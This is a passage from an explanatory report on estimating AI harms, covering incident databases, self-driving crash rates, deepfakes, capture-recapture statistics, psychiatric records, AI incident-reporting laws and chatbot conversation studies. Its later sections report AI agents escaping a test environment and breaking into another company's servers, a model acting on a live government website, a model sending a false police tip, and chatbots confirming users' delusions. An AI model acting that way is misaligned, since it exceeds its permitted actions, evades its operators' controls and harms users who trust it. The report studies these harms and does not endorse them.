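The collision reports are incomplete. Until April 2026 the DMV's rules covered only testing, so companies did not have to report crashes on commercial trips. A Waymo spokesperson told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that most of the company's driving in California is commercial. The Frisc compared Waymo's reports with news coverage and found that the DMV's records did not include a six-car pile-up in January 2025 that involved a Waymo and killed a man and his dog. It isn't clear that the Waymo was at fault. Waymo had reported lesser incidents, such as hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner.

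The mileage figures have the same gap. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4.5 million test miles for the year to November 2024, down from more than 9 million a year earlier. Yet by Waymo's count, its driverless cars alone covered about 18.5 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles during 2024. The paper's denominator halved in its last year while driverless traffic grew. AIID incidents can come from commercial trips as well as tests, so the true rate per mile may have fallen faster than the paper estimates.

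The numerators don't match well either. The AIID series covers the whole country and includes events that are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. Dividing the AIID's 75 incidents by the 793 collision reports that the researchers analysed gives 9%, but this is not the share of crashes that reach the news. Estimating total harm requires the proportion of crashes recorded, which can only be estimated by matching individual AIID entries to collision reports. Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals.

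California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) extends the reporting of collisions and miles to commercial driving, which should make a better comparison possible. The raw reports will still need cleaning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used the reports that companies must send to the federal government. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then about a quarter of the reported crashes, for reasons such as the automation being off or no real crash having happened. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police.

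Only Waymo's crash rate could be calculated, because federal rules do not require companies to report miles and no other company does so voluntarily. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. This is close to what an estimate of net harm requires: a cleaned count, a denominator, and a comparison with what would have happened without the technology. No chatbot company has published anything comparable.

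### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can reliably assign phases from AIID data alone. They propose that panels of experts decide, as in public health, with the statistics as one input. The public already treats informal verdicts as findings. For example, a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the result of a study.

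To show that experts could succeed, the paper tries to reconstruct the history of self-driving cars in California from AIID entries. It excludes Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car, and assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. Three key events emerged from the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion, marked by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. According to the paper, these events identified two of the turning points in the official data that matter most for policy.

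This is thin evidence for expert panels. The authors did the reasoning themselves instead of convening a panel, and they used a single example, which they chose and had the official record for. The matches are also loose. The 2016 event predates the comparison, the 2022 crash came six months after the nearest turning point in the collision reports, and the Cruise suspension came two months after another. The assumption about safety is a bigger problem because it decides in advance whether risk per mile is rising, which the phases are meant to show. The authors admit that their reasoning detects changes in deployment rather than in risk.

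Cars are also an easy case, since a few companies run identifiable fleets in known cities. A convincing test would show several expert panels the AIID entries, but not the registers, for several harms that have good registers, and compare the panels' answers with an algorithm's. Experts may well do better, since they can notice duplicate entries or that a company has left the market, but nobody has yet shown how much better.

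### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

Deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people, and no official register of them exists. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents recorded in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. Using an algorithm that adjusted for media attention and exposure, they placed the decisive break in the trend in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The database gained one incident every three to five months before the break and 6.5 a month afterwards. They call the first 60 months "dormant" and the last 43 "endemic".

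The researchers measured exposure by counting stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can star a program, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs and halved each star's weight every two years, because old tools fall out of use.

Stars are a poor substitute for exposure. A star shows that somebody noticed a program, but not how many deepfakes that person made with it, if any. People who use a commercial service leave no stars. TIME reported an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The index would have counted none of them. Programs may also collect stars because a scandal has put them in the news, so the index may partly measure media attention.

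The choice matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the stars had multiplied too. Suppose incidents and stars both rise fivefold. The adjusted risk would appear unchanged, but the true risk per deepfake would have fallen by three quarters if people made 20 times as many deepfakes, or risen 2.5-fold if they made only twice as many. The paper leaves open whether the risk really returned to normal.

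They did vary the rate at which stars lose weight and found a break every time. But this tests only the choice of rate, and changing the rate moved the break to February 2022 or September 2021. The label is also debatable. The six-phase rule classifies the period after the break as "endemic and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no policy that had lowered the risk. A lasting rise in reported deepfake incidents after 2022 is credible, since statistical choices can hardly explain a twentyfold increase, but it is unknown whether the harm per deepfake rose.

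### Estimating what every list missed

When no register exists, the overlap between incomplete lists can give an idea of how much they all missed. The method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, tag them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that in disease surveillance, appearing on a list replaces the tag.

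Suppose one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂, and m cases are on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the share of all cases that appears on the first:

**m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / total, so total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m**

If one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 cases are on both, the first list contains 40% of the cases on the second. It therefore probably contains about 40% of all cases, which puts the total at about 500. The two lists together contain 290 different cases, so about 210 are on neither.

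*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to killings by US police in 2015. One list came from the *Guardian*, which had searched news reports, and the official list came from death certificates. There were 599 deaths only on the *Guardian*'s list, 36 only on the official list and 487 on both. The formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166 deaths, of which 44 were on neither list. The *Guardian*'s list included 93% of the deaths and the official list only 45%, mostly because coroners did not mention the police on the death certificate.

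News coverage can therefore be nearly complete for some harms. A police killing leaves a body, usually involves a public agency, and attracts local reporters. But a suicide after months of private conversations with a chatbot may look like any other suicide unless a relative finds the chat log.

The method also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same case. In the example above, if the analyst overlooked 20 of the 60 matches, the estimated total would rise from 500 to 750. AI incident lists make such mistakes likely. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AIID sometimes groups closely related events under one title, while AIM can split one event across several entries. Even with names and years of birth, Feldman and colleagues could not match 9% of the newspaper's cases to a death record.

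### Why two news-based lists give too low a total

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, and journalists report 200 of them. One database contains 120 of the reported harms and another contains 100, with 60 in both. The formula gives a total of 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, which matches the number of reported harms but leaves out the other 800. The AIID and AIM both draw mainly on news, so comparing them would at best show how many reported incidents both had missed.

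Copying between lists makes the problem worse. In the earlier example with 500 true cases, suppose the editors of the 150-case list copy 50 new cases from the other list. The overlap grows to 110, and the estimate falls to 200 × 200 / 110, or about 364. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recapture or Precapture?* that when one source passes cases to another, standard methods can be seriously biased, even those that allow for some dependence.

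A third list helps if it finds cases in a different way. Suppose a hospital survey finds 100 of the 1,000 harms at random, whether or not they were in the news. About 12 of these would be in the first database, 10 in the second, and 6 in both. Comparing the first database with the survey gives 120 × 100 / 12 = 1,000, the correct total. The survey also shows that the databases are not independent. If they were, only about one of the survey's 100 cases would be in both (12% of 10%), rather than six. A review, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources for this reason.

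With three lists, statisticians usually fit a model that allows each pair to overlap more or less than it would by chance, and use it to predict the number of cases on none of them. This prediction requires an assumption that the lists cannot confirm, usually that the dependence between two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third. A hospital survey that found only severe injuries would break this assumption, because severe injuries are also the ones that make the news.

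Some harms have no chance of appearing on any list. If a chatbot's wrong advice leaves someone ill for a week and neither the patient nor the doctor suspects the advice, the case will be missing from news databases and from any hospital list of AI-related injuries, and adding more lists of the same kind won't help. Researchers have to look for such cases directly, for instance by asking a random sample of people about their health and separately examining their chatbot use.

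There appears to be no published capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), uses three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of them. The method worked well in a live test, but in simulations a modest change in which actions the logs lost made most of the estimates wrong, and nothing in the output revealed the error.

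The cleaned self-harm counts from the last section show why a quick attempt would fail. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in AIM. If all three were also in the AIID, the formula would give a total of 6. If two were, it would give 9, and if only one was, it would give 18. If none were, it would give no finite answer. Each total would cover only cases in the news.

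Estimating total harm also requires estimating the size of the missing incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) offers a template, since it estimates both the number of unrecorded incidents at sea and the deaths in them. Suppose the 290 recorded incidents in the earlier example injured ten people each. If the 210 missing ones did too, the total is 5,000 injuries. But large incidents are more likely to make the news, so the missing ones may be smaller. If they injured only two people each, the total is 3,320.

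## Reports from clinics and companies

Medical records can contain cases that news-based databases miss, because doctors write notes about their patients regardless of press coverage. AI companies probably hold even better evidence, but they have little reason to share it unless a law requires them to.

### A search through Danish psychiatric notes

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, researchers in Aarhus, looked for harm from chatbots in the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which serve about 1.4 million people. As Petrova (2026) recounts in *AI and mental health*, they searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. These terms appeared in 181 of more than 10 million notes, covering 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the 181 notes independently and discussed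 any disagreements. They concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients.

Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, such as a fixation on counting calories with a chatbot's help. The other 16 fell into smaller groups, including mania and compulsive behaviour. The criteria were broad enough that a patient who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods could count as a case regardless of the chatbot's reply.

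Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, or about 7 in 10,000 patients. This is not a rate of harm, because the numerator counts suspected harms and the denominator includes patients who never used a chatbot. The researchers stress that they cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. A patient who came to believe that ChatGPT was sending secret messages, for example, might otherwise have believed the same of the television. Some patients in the denominator had their last appointment before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

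The true figure could also be higher than 0.07%. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case usually appeared in the notes only if the patient mentioned one and somebody wrote it down. The search would also have missed notes that named a product such as Gemini or Replika without using the word "chatbot".

Nobody knows how many cases the notes missed, but usage surveys give a rough idea. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. These estimates cover the general population and chatbot users, and hardly any exist for patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used chatbots this way, that would be about 13,500 people. The number of patients whose notes mention a chatbot is less than 1% of that. The real share of patients using chatbots this way was probably below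 a quarter, since chatbots were new for much of the period.

Scaling up the 38 cases requires knowing what share of harmful cases staff recorded. If they recorded half, the total would be 76. The total would be about 4,070, or 30% of all patients who used a chatbot, if harm were as common among the users missing from the notes as among the 126 in them. Harm was probably less common among the missing users, because staff are surely more likely to write down a conversation that fed a delusion than one about a recipe. The study's data don't show which total is closer to the truth. The 38 cases aren't a lower bound on the harm chatbots caused either, because some or all of those patients might have deteriorated anyway.

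Mentions of chatbots in the notes became more frequent over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology and suspects that far more cases have gone undetected. As with news-based counts, the rise could reflect better recording or growing use rather than greater danger.

The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and 20 who got help with practical tasks. Subtracting 32 from 38 would not give the net harm, because a psychotic relapse can take away months of healthy life, while an evening's company may do very little good, or a great deal if it prevents a suicide attempt. The notes are also no stronger as evidence that the constructive uses helped than as evidence that the others did damage.

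Others may omit these caveats when they summarise the study. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its news-based monitor, treats the whole study as one event and presents the causal link as established.

### Case reports and the wider literature

Doctors can describe a single patient in much more detail than a search of 10 million notes provides, and the detail often makes causation look more complicated. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the treating doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state. They did not consider it the primary cause of the psychosis.

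The third factor of the accounting formula, the share of cases caused by the model, is hard to estimate when causes interact. Suppose psychosis develops in 10 of every 1,000 people who both take a certain drug and talk to a chatbot about their beliefs. The figure is 4 with the drug alone and 1 with the chatbot alone. Among people with both exposures, removing the chatbot would prevent 6 of the 10 cases, and removing the drug would prevent 9. The attributable fractions are therefore 60% and 90%, which add up to 150%. Both are correct, but an analyst who added the chatbot's cases to the drug's would count some patients twice.

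A doctor also sees only what the patient chooses to reveal. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients tell their doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The doctor then can't judge whether the chatbot's replies encouraged a delusion, challenged it or had nothing to do with it. The review concludes that the published cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

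The number of published cases is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Doctors write up cases that seem new, so reports may increase when a subject becomes fashionable and fall once it is familiar, even if patients keep falling ill. The highest case number in the table of *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* is also not a count of patients, because case 21 is an expert commentary and case 22 is a review of other studies.

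The broader research literature has a different gap. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, screened 3,137 articles and found 119 that dealt with such harms:

| Subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 36 |
| Conceptual work on possible harms | 32 |
| Use of chatbots for mental health support | 29 |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking and studying | 15 |
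| Delusions and psychosis | 7 |

Psychosis has the fewest articles, although it is the subject of some of the most alarming reports, and the reviewers describe these articles as mostly conceptual. Many of the studies on mental health support test chatbots with invented messages in the voice of people in distress and compare the replies with clinical standards. Like the safety tests in the incident databases, these studies measure bad replies rather than injuries. The studies on dependence mostly report correlations between dependence and poor mental health, which could arise because unhappy people seek out chatbots.

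A low rate of harm in a clinical trial cannot simply be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT users to estimate total harm. Diel and colleagues point out that trials usually test chatbots under supervision, often with products built for mental health, whereas most of the severe harms in the literature involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone.

### What drug regulators learn from voluntary reports

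Drug regulators have to watch for harms that are too rare to appear in trials and that doctors may not connect to the drug. One of their main tools is voluntary reporting. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration through MedWatch. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite MedWatch, a central system with different forms for different kinds of reporter, as an example that AI regulators could copy.

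Most drug side effects are never reported to regulators. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of reactions that go unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If regulators receive 100 reports, the median implies about 1,670 reactions, and the ends of that range imply about 560 and 5,000. Even after decades of research on drugs, a correction for under-reporting can easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Correcting for unreported chatbot harms could be even harder, because doctors have no prescription on file to remind them of the exposure.

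Reporting can work much better when harm is easy to notice and several groups report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's databases. Most of the reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. To estimate the total number of collisions, an analyst would need to add only about a tenth to the reported count.

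Regulators mostly use voluntary reports to look for suspicious patterns rather than to estimate totals. The technique is called *disproportionality analysis*. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares how large a share of a product's reports concern a certain harm with the same share for other products:

**PRR = (reports of the harm for this product / all reports for this product) ÷ (reports of the harm for other products / all reports for other products)**

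Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots in the same way:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Delusions make up 20/200, or 10%, of the reports about chatbot A, and 50/2,000, or 2.5%, of the reports about the others. The PRR is 10% / 2.5% = 4. Regulators often treat a PRR as a *signal* that deserves investigation if it is at least 2, is based on at least three reports, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Chatbot A would qualify, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.6.

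A major advantage of the PRR is that it needs no measure of exposure. If chatbot A's users became twice as willing to report every kind of problem, the regulator would have 40 reports of delusions out of 400, and the ratio would still be 4. But the PRR cannot give a total, because if every number in the table were multiplied by 100, it would still be 4, even though there would be 2,000 reports of delusions for chatbot A instead of 20. A ratio of 4 also does not mean that chatbot A's users are four times as likely to develop delusions, because chatbot A might just attract fewer complaints about everything else.

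Changes in reporting can also create or hide a signal. If a newspaper story about delusions prompted 20 more of chatbot A's users to report theirs, the ratio would rise from 4 to 7.3. If a billing error instead led to 800 complaints about chatbot A, delusions would fall to 2% of its reports and the ratio to 0.8, hiding the signal even though nobody's delusions had improved.

Comparing chatbots with one another cannot reveal a harm they all share, which is a more serious problem for estimating total harm. Østergaard argues that chatbots generally tend to validate what users believe. If they all reinforced delusions equally, every chatbot's PRR would be about 1, however many people became ill. Including search engines or social media in the comparison might reveal the harm, but their users may report different things for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the products are. Disproportionality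 analysis is therefore best at finding a chatbot with a problem the others don't have, perhaps after an update.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps that voluntary ones leave, but current laws on advanced AI focus on severe events.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. Since August 2025, these companies have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, but not ordinary chatbots. Providers must tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Article 73 was due to apply from August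 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which that duty depends.

An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could qualify, but most lesser injuries would not. The company can report an injury only after learning of it and connecting it to its model.

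Even some dramatic events are hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet it is unclear whether the company had to report the breach, since it caused no death, injury or serious property damage. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

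California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, some cases of a model deceiving its developer, and harm from catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. They set a shorter deadline of 72 hours and use essentially the same definition.

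Because California's law requires a "single incident", 1,000 suicides in 1,000 different homes would not count as one catastrophe, even if a chatbot contributed to all of them. This is reasonable for laws meant to give early warning of disasters, but it means the register could be empty despite a very large amount of harm. It may well be close to empty, since according to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an AI agent escaping its developer's controls has clearly met the threshold.

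Older US laws cover some of the remaining cases, but they don't focus on injuries to users either. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leak. A company could therefore have to notify customers of a data leak but have no general duty to report that its chatbot had encouraged a customer's delusions.

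### What US federal bodies asked for in autumn 2026

Federal bodies focused on AI agents that take actions nobody asked for. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. But as Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes by their agents.

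The task force also began planning a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

A day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's controls. The agencies also ask companies to share near misses, preserve evidence and analyse root causes.

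It is somewhat unclear what counts as a control incident. By Hoefer's account, an incident need not affect anyone outside the company, but the announcement from the NSA (2026), the intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, refers to actions "with real-world impacts". The choice of definition could change a count enormously, because companies run huge numbers of tests that affect nothing outside the company. Counts also depend on how hard companies look for incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

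Delays between an incident and its disclosure would complicate any trend in these reports, as they do in news-based counts. In Hoefer's example, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October.

In November the task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The only federal document from these months that came close to addressing everyday harm was a workshop report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report also covers harms from misuse and malfunction. It summarises participants' views and suggests future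 work, but it creates no duty to report.

The table shows how these definitions apply to six events. Except for the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are interpretations of the definitions, not official decisions.

| Event | EU, Article 55 | California and New York | Federal guidance on control incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's servers | Unclear | No, according to California officials | Yes |
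| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | Probably | No | No |
| A chatbot feeds a patient's delusion, which leads to a month in hospital | Possibly | No | No |
| A scammer uses a chatbot to steal $5,000 | Probably not | No | No |
| Bad advice prolongs a minor illness by a week | No | No | No |
| A student gradually stops being able to write without help | No | No | No |

The US rules would leave out almost everything in the first section's accounting formula, while the EU's would include some of the severe cases. None of these rules would provide data on mild and widespread harms, even if every company complied fully. China goes further in one respect. Wei and Heim note that since 2023 it has required generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems. However, companies must report illegal content to the government, not injuries.

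### Proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and medicines. They describe seven choices in designing such a system: its goal, who reports to whom, what type of incident it covers, whether near misses count, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

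They find that a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine will reveal as little as it can, and a promise of leniency makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. One solution is to run two systems, such as a confidential one for employees and a public one that can trigger investigations. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and others.

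Wei and Heim's case for collecting reports from many kinds of people is especially relevant to chatbots. Pesticide injuries can reach the authorities through farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, because no single group sees all of them. Likewise, a psychiatrist may see a chatbot user's delusion, a relative may find the chat log, and only the company knows how many other users received the same kind of reply. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It warns that voluntary reporting in healthcare has missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

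Other proposals aim at severe failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace which agent did what, and rules on which data companies must keep. It suggests piloting legal protection for companies that come forward, to encourage early and candid reports. These measures would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, and a record of near misses would be useful for estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened. The measures would help much less with counting ordinary injuries, although preserved chat logs could help establish what a chatbot told an injured user.

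Matias and Zhang (2026), of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticise the RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* because its coverage depends on the computing power and money used to train a model. A smaller model can do a lot of damage if somebody gives it access to a bank account. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also point out that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what happens after the download. Reports would have to come from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that build products on these models. This would fill a gap, because even perfect reporting by the largest developers would miss injuries from models running on other people's computers.

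Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They therefore want strong rules on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They add that reports from different companies will be hard to combine without common standards for describing incidents, since one company might file a report for each affected user and another for each faulty update.

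An analyst cannot estimate total harm from reports without knowing what share of cases goes unreported, however many reports there are. Clinics could help to measure that share by asking every patient about chatbots instead of waiting for the subject to come up. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* provides a structure for such questions, covering whether and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their grasp of reality, their safety and their daily lives. Asking everyone would also show how many patients use chatbots without any problem, the denominator the Danish study lacked.

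Suppose a group of clinics did this and found 40 patients with suspected harm, 4 of whom already appeared in a national system of voluntary reports. That would suggest the system contains about 10% of cases, so 300 reports nationwide would mean about 3,000 cases. With only 40 patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, which puts the total between 1,250 and 10,000. If the clinics found 400 patients, 40 of them in the system, the range would narrow to between about 2,300 and 4,300. These estimates would still count suspected cases, and they would depend on the clinics' patients being representative of affected people across the country, including those who never see a doctor.

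## Estimates from companies' conversation data

Chatbot companies store the conversations in which many harms begin, including harms that no doctor or journalist hears about. There are too many conversations for people to read them all, so the companies estimate how often something happens by having software check a sample.

### How a company counts a rare event

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its users talk about planning suicide in a given week. It first has to define what counts, which might include a plan to take an overdose but not a scene in a user's novel. It then draws a random sample of 1 million users. A *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, flags the conversations of 1,500 of them. Clinicians read some of the flagged conversations and agree with two thirds of the flags they check, which leaves an estimated 1,000 users. They also read some unflagged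 conversations and estimate that the classifier missed about 250 more users. The total is therefore 1,250 users per million, or 0.125%. If the company has 800 million weekly users, that is 1 million people a week.

The estimate depends heavily on the definition. A looser definition, such as one that counts any mention of hopelessness, could multiply the estimate without any change in what users write.

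### OpenAI's figures

The best-known estimates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table's third column shows the number of people each of the company's percentages implies, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages |
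|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap, and the number of people in at least one row could be from 1.2 million to just under 3 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to millions of people a week who show emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, which is correct only if the overlap between those two groups is fairly small.

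None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will use a popular product. The third row comes closest to measuring an effect of the chatbot, since people can become attached to ChatGPT only by using it, but an attached user might have been lonelier without it.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentages. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) gives a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gives no new rates. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

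Other companies have published less. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no figure from Google for how many users of Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, have conversations about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its suicide and self-harm classifier in December 2025 but did not say how often the classifier flags a conversation. Balayn et al. (2026) find that published information on how people use generative AI is scattered across business reports, marketing materials, research papers and other documents, which often differ in the questions they cover and the methods they use.

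### Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs and choices

However, Anthropic has published a detailed study of a broader kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment*, defined as holding false beliefs about reality, making moral judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's own values.

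The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness, but whether this causes harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

A small language model first discarded conversations in which the user had malicious aims and those that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret.

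| Type | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

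About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly 720 of them, or one in ten, showed signs that it had occurred. For action distortion the proportion was about one in fifty. The last column includes cases with moderate potential as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not show that 63% of severe cases led to real distortion.

In some of the severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to agree that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking the user. Some users who came to hold such beliefs ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, with consequences that included financial losses and social isolation. But the researchers also counted statements such as "you've opened my eyes" as evidence that a user had adopted a false belief. The 0.048% figure therefore includes both serious harm and changes of mind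 that may have had no further effect.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back and tell it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier rarely flags harm where there was none. If it misjudged one in ten of the 7,200 conversations, false alarms could account for all 720 cases.

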